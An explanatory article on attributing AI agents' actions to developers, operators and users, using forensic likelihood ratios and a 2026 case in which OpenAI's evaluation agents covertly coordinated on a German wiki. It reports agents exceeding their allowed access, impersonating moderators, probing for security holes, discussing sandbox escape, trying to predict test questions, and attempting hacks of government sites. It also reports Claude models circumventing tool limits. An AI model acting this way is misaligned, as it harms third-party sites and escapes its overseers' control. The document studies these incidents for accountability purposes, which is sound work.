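# Attributing the actions of AI agents to a model, a developer or an operator

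## What does it mean to attribute an agent's action, and to whom?

In computer security, attribution means finding out who or what is behind an event on a network. An AI agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser or an email account, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. Agents make attribution harder because several organisations usually have a part in one agent, and the people it affects may see no sign of any of them. Attribution also covers two different tasks. Identification establishes as fact which model, company, account or person was behind an action. Responsibility is a moral or legal judgement about who must answer for it.

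Suppose Ines runs a small forum where gardeners swap seeds. One Friday night, a new member posts nine hundred nearly identical questions about prices and repeatedly requests every page of the forum until the server stops responding. The next morning, Ines wants to know whose agent this was.

A complete attribution of the agent's actions would have to name six parties. The developer, an AI laboratory, trained a model and made it open-weight by publishing its parameters for anyone to download. The fine-tuner, a second company, trained that model further on sales conversations. The hosting provider, a cloud company, runs the result on its servers and charges for each call. A software firm wrote the scaffold, the program around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. The operator, a garden-supply shop, subscribed to that software and set the agent to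 researching the local market. The user, an employee of the shop, typed "find out what people round here pay for seed" on Friday afternoon and went home.

| Party | What it controls | How it might have prevented the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original training and the release | Train the model to back off when a site slows down |
| Fine-tuner | The further training | Test whether the model kept that habit |
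| Hosting provider | Servers, customer accounts, logs of model calls | Suspend an account with abnormal use |
| Scaffold maker | Tools, default instructions, limits on the loop | Cap the number of requests per site |
| Operator | The task, the connected tools, the account | Watch the first run |
| User | The request | Ask for less |

Products combine these roles in different ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documents 30 widely used agents and compares who controls what. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, a maker of business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers, so the finished agent has two makers, and neither can fully see the other's part.

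### Levels of identification

"Whose agent was it?" involves several questions. The first is whether there was an agent at all, and Ines could get this wrong in either direction. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that bots testing stolen passwords made 414,210 visits to one marketplace while posing as AI agents, and that a real agent posed as an ordinary desktop browser. Staufer and colleagues found the second kind of disguise in commercial products. Of their 30 agents, 6 explicitly present themselves to websites much as the Chrome browser does and connect from residential or local addresses. Only 7 publish stable identifying text and address ranges that a website could use to check a visitor.

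Suppose Ines is right that it was an agent, and something in the wording of the posts points to a model family. She still wouldn't know who built the agent or who ran it, because nearly all the agents in the index run on one of three families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Knowing the product would not necessarily tell her the model either, since 9 of the 30 let the customer choose among models from different companies.

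Identifying the exact version is a separate problem, and a difficult one in this case. The posts may resemble the laboratory's original model closely enough to identify the family, although the pushy questioning came from the fine-tuner's sales data. The family is enough to identify the developer of a closed model, but with an open-weight model it identifies only the first developer, and there may be others. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which agent companies mostly take models from outside providers or derive their own from open-source projects. Ines also can't tell from the developer's name who holds the records. If another company served the model, the laboratory may have no records to search.

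The account is the next level below the developer. A website can sometimes act at this level without learning anything about the person. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a hashed user ID, a code that stands in for one user and lets a site act on a single account even when many people share the agent. Ines could use it to block the shop without affecting the agent's other customers, though it would not give her a name.

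Linking an account to a person has long been difficult. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay on hacking by humans, Lin separates three answers to "who did it?": a machine, the person at the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a computer at a US Defense Department facility comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George controls her machine from Greece. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose head recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence who complained about activity at the facility. Tracing the traffic to a computer George uses would still not prove that he pressed the keys.

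The middle level of Lin's scheme, the person who pressed the keys, is hard to apply to agents. The employee typed one sentence, and the model and scaffold produced the nine hundred posts. An investigator who identifies the employee has found the person who started the run, but may not have found anyone who intended to send so many posts.

How far down Ines needs to trace the flood depends on her goal, a point Lin makes about attribution generally. To stop the flood, she can block an address. To get compensation, she needs a person or company she can sue. To prevent a repeat elsewhere, she needs the model version and the scaffold's settings, and the employee's name is nearly useless for that.

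### From identification to responsibility

Forensic scientists routinely keep these matters separate. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, distinguishes the source of a trace (whose blood is this?), the activity behind it (did he strike her?) and the offence (was it a criminal assault?). Experts may give opinions on source and activity, but the court decides guilt. The guidance warns that confusing the levels can produce misleading testimony and wrong verdicts. In the case of Ines's forum, which model wrote the posts is a question of source and whether the shop's agent brought down the server is a question of activity, but an expert on language models has no special standing to say whether the shop was reckless.

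*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four senses of "responsible": being a cause of something, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. An actor counts as a cause if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The published model, the sales training, the missing cap on requests, the shop's subscription and the employee's sentence were all causes of the flood by this test, so causal responsibility rules out hardly anyone on the list.

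Moral responsibility requires more. According to Porter and colleagues, the actor must have been a cause, had a practical choice, and been in a position to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a duty or of a standard of care that others could expect. The employee, who typed an ordinary request into a commercial product, probably fails the foresight condition. The scaffold maker probably meets all of the conditions if it shipped a browsing loop without a cap.

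Legal liability has its own conditions, which vary with the branch of law, and a blameworthy party may not meet them. Some rules also impose liability on blameless parties, because they don't require fault. Under the framework, an AI system can be a cause but cannot be morally responsible, on the ground that it cannot choose to act otherwise. Philosophers may dispute that ground. The claim that an AI system cannot be legally liable is firmer, since no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so Ines will need to find a human being or a company to hold liable.

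She can make some of these judgements before she identifies anyone. On Saturday morning, she can reasonably think that whoever let the agent loose without a limit was careless. But she cannot hold anybody to account without a name, at least in the sense that *No One to Blame* (2026) borrows from the scholar Mark Bovens. Accountability in that sense is a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, which can ask questions, pass judgement and attach consequences.

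### Many hands

Knowing the name of every party involved would not settle who is responsible. Porter and colleagues describe AI as an acute case of the "problem of many hands", in which so many actors influence what a system does that it becomes extremely difficult to trace responsibility to any one of them accurately or fairly. The problem would remain even if all six parties wrote to Ines on Monday and admitted their part, because each could point to a measure that another party in the table might have taken.

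*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes case studies in which people steered working agents into acting against their owners' interests, for instance by destroying files or running endless loops that used up resources. Those who could be blamed included the owner, the user who triggered the action, the organisation that deployed the agent, and the framework developers who had given it unrestricted access to a computer's command line. The paper concludes that under current designs responsibility can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced.

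One response is to divide responsibility by formula. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) examines an agent's failure on a web-navigation task and uses the recorded steps to assign responsibility for parts of it. The developer of one of the agent's skills had not specified the limits of what it should retrieve. The platform operator had not enforced limits on navigation, and the agent's developer had deployed the combination without verifying it as a whole. The end user's share is negligible unless that user had authorised the behaviour or been warned of the risk. The record is useful because it links each party to a particular omission. Calculating exact shares, however, also requires someone to decide how much each kind of failing counts, which cannot be read from the log.

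Without a principled way to divide responsibility, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the harm. Porter and colleagues discuss two terms for such a person. A "liability sink" absorbs the legal consequences of a wider failure, and a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. With AI agents, blame may similarly fall on whoever is easiest to find. Tracing methods that end at an account will tend to identify the shop or its employee, whether or not they are at fault.

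### Why the evidence is split

Ines has nine hundred posts and a server log of network addresses. Lin describes how investigators trace an address by looking up the internet provider and subpoenaing it for the subscriber's name. They may still get nothing, because the provider deleted its records after a short time or has many customers sharing one address. For an agent, even a successful trace may lead only to the machine on which the scaffold ran.

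The hosting provider has the other half of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this division an observability gap. The affected party sees what the agent did, the accounts it used on the site and its network traffic, none of which reveals the company serving the model or the customer account behind it. The hosting provider, if it keeps logs, has the model's input and output, the time, the session and the customer's account, but it does not see what the scaffold did with the output. The cloud company's logs may therefore contain a session full of pages about heirloom tomatoes, with nothing to identify it as the session that took down a forum.

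Only the operator's side, where the scaffold runs, has both halves of the evidence, and the operator may be careless, hostile or unaware that anything happened. Somebody therefore has to bring the outside parties together. After the 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, investigators attributed the attack only once Hugging Face's investigation connected with OpenAI's. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there is no separate hosting provider to ask.

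Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers leave the same gap, and that ordinary investigation can close it in individual incidents through platform records, payment trails and legal process. They worry that agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them one at a time. The problem already affects small sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by September 2026, including a high-school chemistry class's wiki. Much of this lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had posted, but for most of the newly found sites they could not tell which company, if any, was behind the activity.

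### Weighing a clue

With half the evidence missing, investigators fall back on clues such as a turn of phrase, a working habit or a time of day. Forensic statisticians have a rule for how far a clue should move anyone. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, give it in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the clue, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the alternative is true.

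Suppose the posts on Ines's forum use an odd phrase. She tests some models on a similar task, and the phrase appears in 30 of 100 runs of model A and in 1 of 100 runs of the other models, which gives a likelihood ratio of 30. If model A powers one in twenty of the agents that visit sites like hers, the prior odds for model A are 1 to 19. The posterior odds are then 30 to 19, a probability of about 61%. If she had started from even odds, the probability would have been about 97%.

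Ines can't conclude that the odds are 30 to 1 in favour of model A without accounting for the prior. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this mistake the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. A clue may be far more probable under one hypothesis than under another without making that hypothesis the more likely one overall. Nine hundred posts from one run are also not nine hundred independent clues, so multiplying the ratio by itself for each post would make Ines more certain than the evidence justifies.

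The ratio also depends on which model is the alternative. If the alternative is a model trained on model A's outputs, and it uses the phrase in 25 runs of 100, the ratio drops to 1.2. On a verbal scale that Morrison and colleagues reproduce, a ratio between 0.5 and 2 supports neither side. Guessing the frequencies without testing is risky even for professionals. In one study they cite, forensic handwriting practitioners estimated how common particular features were, and their estimates differed from the measured frequencies by 20 percentage points on average.

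## How were the agents on a German wiki traced to OpenAI?

In September 2026, four researchers with no access to any AI company's records concluded that OpenAI was behind thousands of posts on DSE wiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. OpenAI confirmed it the next day. The wiki was 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, counted about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki, where they were active from late May to early July. The agents were working on timed research questions and used the wiki to share answers and advice with each other.

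After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the researchers wanted to know whether other agents were active on the open internet. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) recounts that they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of site such agents might be able to write to, and its list included old wikis. OpenAI's agents had used a hidden message board in the same months, which made OpenAI a more likely source than most, even before considering any evidence from the wiki itself. However, people who start from an OpenAI incident may also be too quick to attribute whatever they find to OpenAI.

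DSE wiki gave them evidence that outsiders rarely get. It kept its edit history, so they could rebuild most of the pages a moderator had deleted. It also publicly logged the network addresses of visitors, including people who only read a page. Ines has addresses in her server log too, but nobody outside her forum can check the conclusions she draws from them.

### The names

The agents signed their posts with more than 3,700 names they had made up. About half of the names referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

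Models are often wrong about where they come from. Their training text includes a lot of writing about ChatGPT and by ChatGPT, and some models pick up its identity from it. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a test of 102 models, 38 of which identified themselves as a different model at least once without being prompted to. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%. In one example, the DeepSeek model reasoned that it should answer as ChatGPT, an assistant developed by OpenAI.

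A mention of OpenAI therefore hardly helps to distinguish OpenAI's agents from a swarm running that DeepSeek model. It would be stronger evidence if the other candidate were a model that rarely misidentifies itself. The names on the wiki are also more specific than the usual mistake. A model that misidentifies itself tends to use the name ChatGPT, whereas "OAIResearchMar26" looks like the label of a research project, though an agent could have invented it.

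Names are easy to fake, since any operator can instruct its agents to put "OpenAI" in their signatures. The 3,700 names are not independent clues either, because a newcomer could copy the style of earlier posts. The number of names is more useful as a sign of scale. There were about five posts per name, which suggests many short runs, and few organisations have both a reason to run so many agents and the money to do it. But a single program could also generate thousands of names, so the number is only suggestive.

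A deliberate impostor is also unlikely because someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would want people to see the posts. These were thousands of notes about statistical look-ups on a site that almost nobody read, and months passed without a tip-off.

### The addresses behind the edits

About 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 agent edits on the wiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

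An IP address is harder to fake than a name. To edit a wiki page, a computer has to exchange several messages with the server, which sends its replies to the address the computer gave. If the address is made up, the sender never receives the replies and the edit fails. But a sender can relay its traffic through somebody else's machine, as these agents sometimes did. Von Arx and colleagues also found them using Amazon's and DigitalOcean's clouds and Tor, a network that hides where a connection started.

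The larger weakness is that anyone can rent a machine on Azure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, describes it only as infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses. If a quarter of the other organisations capable of running such a swarm would have run it on Azure, the Azure addresses favour OpenAI by a likelihood ratio of at most 4. The 98.5% is still good evidence of one operator, or at least one shared system, because thousands of unrelated people running their own agents would probably have posted from many networks.

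### Page fetches from ChatGPT-User

Some requests for the wiki's pages came from IP addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT-User, the tool that opens web pages for ChatGPT. Any program can identify itself as ChatGPT-User, but sending a request from those addresses is much harder without using OpenAI's systems. The addresses are therefore stronger evidence of a link to OpenAI than the use of Azure is.

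The ChatGPT-User requests reveal little about who was using OpenAI's systems. According to OpenAI's documentation for website owners, ChatGPT-User may visit a page when a user asks ChatGPT a question, and OpenAI does not use it for automatic crawling. A customer who pasted a link to the wiki into ChatGPT would leave this trace, as would a reader who wanted a translation from German. The requests also show only that something read the pages, not who wrote them.

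### The visits from OpenAI and the sudden stop

The wiki's first visits from addresses registered to OpenAI came on 21 June. The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, after editing on 26 of the previous 30 days. Four days later, the wiki had visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses. That day accounts for 30% of all the activity that Von Arx and colleagues attribute to individuals at OpenAI. They concluded that OpenAI had found the message board and probably intervened.

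The visits alone are weak evidence, because OpenAI's staff would have had good reason to look at a site full of agents claiming to come from OpenAI, whoever was running them. They are informative because the posting stopped straight afterwards, and OpenAI cannot ordinarily switch off another company's agents. An outsider would also find this sequence very hard to fake, since it would take both access to OpenAI's network and control of the swarm.

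Coincidence is a more serious alternative. The agents edited DSE wiki over 40 days, from 24 May to 2 July. If the main burst of posting was equally likely to end on any of those days, the chance that it would end on the day of the first visit or the day after was 2 in 40, or 1 in 20. If OpenAI would almost certainly have stopped its own agents within a day of finding them, the likelihood ratio is about 20. That figure is too high, because the researchers noticed this coincidence after seeing the data and could have noticed others.

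The moderator's clean-up does not explain the stop very well, because the agents kept posting and became more inventive as pages were deleted. On 19 June, for example, an agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. The run may have reached its planned end on 22 June, and nobody outside could rule that out. A last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic, fits badly with a complete shutdown, although a separate run could have produced it.

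### Combining the clues

The formula from forensic statistics shows how clues this weak can add up. Suppose ten organisations, including OpenAI, were equally likely to run such a swarm, giving OpenAI prior odds of 1 to 9. If OpenAI's agents were ten times as likely as anyone else's to choose these names and four times as likely to post from Azure, the odds become 40 to 9, a probability of about 82%. Adding the sudden stop, with its ratio of 20, raises the odds to 800 to 9, or about 99%. With a ratio of only 5 for the stop, the probability is still about 96%.

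These inputs are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the clues are independent. They would not be independent if an impostor were responsible, because anyone pretending to be OpenAI would use OpenAI's name and might well rent machines on Azure to match. The only evidence against an impostor would then be the timing of the stop and the oddity of staging a hoax where nobody would see it.

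### OpenAI's own agents or a customer's?

Much of this evidence would look the same if a large customer had rented OpenAI's models and run its agents on Azure. Even the fact that the agents stopped would fit that explanation, because OpenAI can suspend a customer's account. To decide whether OpenAI was the operator as well as the developer, the researchers had to look at what the agents were doing.

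According to the posts, each agent received a series of questions, usually five, and had to look up the answers on the web. One agent believed it had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, followed by 43 minutes and 30 seconds of "downtime" in which it could search and experiment without knowing the next question. Some agents tried to work out how the system generated its random choices so that they could predict upcoming questions.

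Hiding the questions makes sense for testing or training a model, which is mainly what a developer does, but a business that wanted the answers would have no reason to hide them. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that these were internal agents, though they couldn't tell whether the task was for training or testing. The agents' names fit this conclusion, since a customer's agent has less reason to call itself an OpenAI researcher. Their environment also fits, since it let them read the web but was supposed to stop them writing to it. Willison inferred from one of the posts that their web traffic passed through a filter belonging to OpenAI.

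The agents' conduct on the wiki may be another clue to their origin. They impersonated its moderators and looked for security holes in its software, which a commercial product might have refused to do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the models in that evaluation ran without the cyber safeguards, standard instructions and automatic review that the company uses in its products. Similar conditions would explain the behaviour on the wiki, but this is an argument by analogy, and agents with safeguards also misbehave.

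The best alternative explanation is still that an outside testing company ran the agents. Such a company might also set timed questions, restrict its agents' access to the web and run OpenAI's models on Azure. The posts don't entirely rule this out, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the link to OpenAI as partly an educated guess. The agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, was the evidence most likely to settle the question, but only OpenAI had it.

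### Were these the agents that attacked Hugging Face?

OpenAI had already acknowledged one swarm of misbehaving agents. Von Arx and colleagues thought the agents on the wiki were probably a different swarm, though the dates alone do not show this because the two incidents overlapped.

| Date in 2026 | Agents on the wikis | Agents in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 May | First attempt to edit a public wiki | First messages to each other inside OpenAI |
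| 24–26 May | First successful post on DSE wiki | First use of a flaw in an internal server to reach the internet |
| 16–22 June | Peak of activity, then the stop | |
| 1–2 July | Last edits | |
| 9–13 July | | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face |

The stronger argument is that OpenAI had given the two groups different tasks and different access. Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki agents had permission to use the web, which they needed for their look-up questions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Their message board was also in a different place. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist joined an outside review of the attack, describes an unsanctioned board on a server where OpenAI stored software packages. An OpenAI spokesperson also told reporters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

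The "zz" prefix, a naming habit already known from the Hugging Face case, suggests some connection between the agents there and those on the wiki. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the habit originated on the wiki, where a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and pages starting with "zz" would be deleted last. If the habit carried over to a setting without that moderator, the agents may have had something in common beyond being run by the same company. Willison asks whether training rewarded runs that used the wiki and so built knowledge of it into the model, in which case later agents would have started with that knowledge.

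The two groups could therefore be separate runs of the same model or of closely related ones. If so, the researchers would still be right about the runs, but an investigator trying to identify which model version needs fixing might have to treat both incidents together.

### OpenAI's answer

When the report came out on Friday 4 September, OpenAI declined to say whether the agents were its own, and TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026) noted that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution. However, two people familiar with the matter had already told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Their account did not depend on interpreting names or addresses, so it was a better check on the researchers' conclusion than another analysis of the same logs would have been.

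SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that on Saturday OpenAI acknowledged what it now called the "wiki incident" and described the agents that had written to outside websites as its own. The researchers were therefore right that OpenAI had both developed the agents and run them itself.

OpenAI's confirmation does not verify every step of their reasoning. Nolan points out that the statement left out what the company knew and when it learned of the activity, so it did not establish that the visitors of 21 June caused the stop on 22 June. The timing was the strongest clue in the case, and it could still be partly a coincidence even though the conclusion was correct.

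One success also doesn't show how often such inferences are right. They can be checked this way only when a company is willing to answer, and OpenAI answered after a detailed public report and leaks from its own staff.

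## What can investigators conclude when the traces are thinner?

The DSE wiki had a public record of its edits and visitors' addresses. Few other places that agents used in 2026 had such complete records, so investigators had to judge how closely one set of traces resembled another.

The search for more sites began within hours of the wiki report. Axios reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own agent and told it to look elsewhere for the wiki agents' odd names and repeated phrases. Nolan (2026) reported the first results on 9 September in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported more than 10 newly found sites, citing six independent investigations and data its reporters had reviewed.

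An exact match with one of the odder names on the wiki is good evidence of a link between two sites if the post dates from before 4 September. Hardly anyone had seen those names by then, so a post from June that uses one is unlikely to be a joke. In a post from late September, the same name is much weaker evidence, because anyone could have copied it from the published data.

However, this way of searching will miss another company's swarm if its agents sign their posts differently, and whatever it finds will look like OpenAI's work because the search selected for that resemblance. An investigator who then cites the resemblance as evidence against OpenAI is using the same clue twice. If several of the six investigations started from the same list of names, they also support each other less than independent investigations would.

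### Records from two go-between services

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found larger sets of records. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 scans on a security service that opens web addresses for its users and reports what it finds. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages on request. Agents had apparently used both services to reach data they could not get directly.

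When an agent visits a site through a go-between, the site's own log is of little help. If an agent had visited Ines's forum through urlquery.net, her server would have recorded one of urlquery.net's IP addresses. The service's public scans show which web addresses it was asked to open and when, but not who asked. They are also incomplete, because users can keep their scans private.

The researchers first had to decide whether agents had sent the requests. The speed of the requests rules out a person typing, but not an ordinary scraping program. On 17 June, a US Department of Education website received more than 200,000 requests through the archive, an average of over two per second if they were spread across the whole day.

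A better sign of an agent is that it changes its approach when something fails. On 6 March, an unidentified requester tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a direct request failed, it tried a page-to-text converter, and when that failed too, it wrote its own program into a web address. A simple script would have repeated the direct request. A person could have improvised in the same way, but the last technique reappears in thousands of requests from mid-April onwards, which makes a person less likely.

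The purpose of the requests also helps investigators distinguish agents from human hackers. A human hacker has little reason to attack a national archive for information about divorces between 1905 and 1911, but an agent might do so if it were trying to answer a research question and couldn't open a page. Even so, Cable and colleagues describe the 30,000 scans only as "potentially from agents".

### How sure the researchers were

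The first report labels its evidence "higher" or "moderate" confidence on a timeline. Its authors date the clearer agent activity from 6 March. They also found bursts of requests in November 2025 for theme-park statistics and Thai government data, but these requests used simpler methods, and they are less confident that the same agents sent them.

They suggest that the agents may have learned these workarounds over one or more training runs, starting with plain look-ups in November and trying to get past security by May. If that is right, successive versions of one developer's model sent the requests. They say the evidence does not prove this explanation. The records would look much the same if a more capable swarm from another company had started using the service in the spring.

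A confidence grade can refer to the claim that agents were involved or to the claim that the agents were OpenAI's. Together, the two reports describe hacking attempts against five organisations, all apparently unsuccessful. The researchers treat all five as the work of agents, but their confidence about whose agents were involved varies.

| Target | Dates in 2026 | Whose agents? |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | No direct link to the wiki swarm |
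| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | Linked to the wiki swarm |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Not confidently attributed to OpenAI |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Apparently OpenAI's |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Linked to the wiki swarm |

### Links to the wiki swarm

Cable and colleagues base the links for Data USA and the Australian institute on shared targets, tactics and timing. Earlier reporting had already shown agents using both sites, as well as the New Mexico library. The researchers make no direct link for the library, so they evidently did not think a shared target was enough.

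The timing is more persuasive. The requests with programs packed into web addresses became common in mid-April and collapsed on 22 June, the same day as the wiki activity. If they had been equally likely to stop on any day in those ten weeks, the chance of a match would have been about 1 in 70. A single operator shutting down its agents would produce a match almost every time. As with the sudden stop on the wiki, the resulting likelihood ratio of 70 is an upper limit, and a "collapse" is not always easy to date. The match is still hard to explain if the two sets of agents belonged to unrelated companies.

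This evidence points to OpenAI only indirectly. The timing connects the urlquery.net requests to the wiki swarm, which OpenAI has confirmed was its own. That confirmation does not cover the hacking attempts, so attributing them to OpenAI depends on the link between the two sets of agents. It is also unclear who was responsible for the similar requests that continued until at least 16 September. OpenAI may have had other agents running, or another operator's agents may have found the same workaround.

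Timing is much less useful in the RubyGems case. RubyGems is the public library from which programmers download Ruby packages, and Cable and colleagues' timeline includes a hack of it from 5 May to 18 June. The hack overlaps with the wiki activity for 26 days, but any long incident that spring would have too. It also ended four days before the wiki agents stopped. These dates are compatible with another OpenAI run and with another company's agents, so an attribution would have to rest on other evidence, such as RubyGems' account and network logs.

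### What Australia and OpenAI confirmed

Transluce published its first report on the day Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a breach of a public health website. He said an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" it, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged its involvement in a statement.

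AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) identifies the breached site as the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a separate portal with aggregate figures on health spending. The breach therefore does not confirm the researchers' finding about the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed non-public files on the Medicare portal, whereas the scans contain no evidence that the attempt on the institute succeeded.

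Published accounts also differ on the date of the breach. AsiaOne gives 18 July, and Coker gives June. A breach in June could easily have been part of the same activity as the attempt on the institute, but by 18 July the wiki agents had been silent for more than two weeks.

The government's investigation may still have covered the institute. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised, and Cable and colleagues think the announcement "likely" overlaps with the incident they found. OpenAI's involvement is therefore confirmed for the Medicare portal but remains a well-supported inference for the institute.

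### A question anyone could have asked

The requests to the US Department of Education closely matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of web-research tasks that Google released for testing AI systems. The question asks which of four states (South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia) had the most school counsellors in 2017–18 relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. Cable and colleagues found requests for the same school year, category of bullying and four states. There are 230,300 ways to choose four states out of fifty, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

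A match with a DeepSearchQA question is good evidence of what the agents were doing, but very weak evidence of who ran them. Anyone can download DeepSearchQA, so OpenAI, Google, a university or a start-up choosing between products might use it to test a model. If OpenAI was no more likely than the other candidates to use this question, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the match should not make investigators more suspicious of OpenAI. The match does make it more likely that the operator was training or testing a model, which would exclude most ordinary users of agents.

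The requests contained a better clue, a tag beginning with "oai" that appeared in more than 10,000 of them, roughly one in twenty. Of those, 99.6% were attempts to answer the same question. In the example that Cable and colleagues published, the number after "oai" is a standard computer timestamp, counted in seconds since 1970, for a moment 16 seconds before the archive saved the page. The tag was therefore probably there to make each web address unique, a common way to get a fresh copy of a page. Any letters would have worked, so "oai" was a free choice. The tag also has the label "zz", which resembles the "zz" names on the wiki.

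"Oai" has the same weaknesses as the names on the wiki, since models can be wrong about their developer and anyone can type it. Libraries also use it as an abbreviation for the Open Archives Initiative, a project for sharing catalogue records, although a reference to that project would be odd in requests to a schools database.

### Confidence lost and gained in the retelling

News reports differed on how sure the researchers were that the agents involved in the Department of Education activity came from OpenAI. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, wrote that the agents appeared to originate from OpenAI. They also quoted Transluce as calling some other activity it had found "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, had no qualifier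 such as "appeared".

Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) erred in the other direction. It applied the statement that Transluce did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI" to both the American and Canadian cases. In the original report, that sentence refers only to Library and Archives Canada.

OpenAI had not confirmed the Education Department attempt when these stories began to appear. On 25 September it disclosed that its models had accessed Census Bureau data and public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites. Huamani and Burke report only that OpenAI was reviewing Transluce's findings.

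### The best-known suspect

The Canadian case consists of 899 requests, 13 of which included hacking attempts. Cable and colleagues say the tactics are consistent with activity they have attributed to OpenAI. The agents used Arquivo.pt, collected obscure information aggressively and probed for security weaknesses. The first requests also came on the day of the Data USA attempt, but the wiki swarm was active on most days then, so the shared date adds little evidence of a link.

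The tactics are stronger evidence that OpenAI was the operator if fewer other swarms would have used them. If one in three would have, the likelihood ratio is 3. An investigator who starts with ten equally likely operators, including OpenAI, would then raise OpenAI's probability from 10% to 25%. An investigator who starts from even odds, because OpenAI has just confirmed a similar swarm, would raise it to 75%.

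Starting from higher odds is reasonable, since OpenAI's agents were behaving like this in the same weeks. But in this example the higher starting odds turn a doubtful attribution into a fairly confident one, with no change in the Canadian evidence. The starting odds also depend on which companies have disclosed their incidents. Investigators will readily suspect a developer that has disclosed one before, and may not think of a developer that has kept quiet.

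In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had used URL-shortening services to get around limits in their page-fetching tool, and had worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. These methods differ from those in the Transluce reports, but using a public web service to get past a tool's limits is close to what the agents did with urlquery.net. A general resemblance to OpenAI's agents is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in September.

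Some of Anthropic's cases involved American federal, state and local government websites, so OpenAI could in principle have been blamed for something Claude did. There is no public evidence that this happened. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, so outsiders cannot compare most of its cases with Transluce's.

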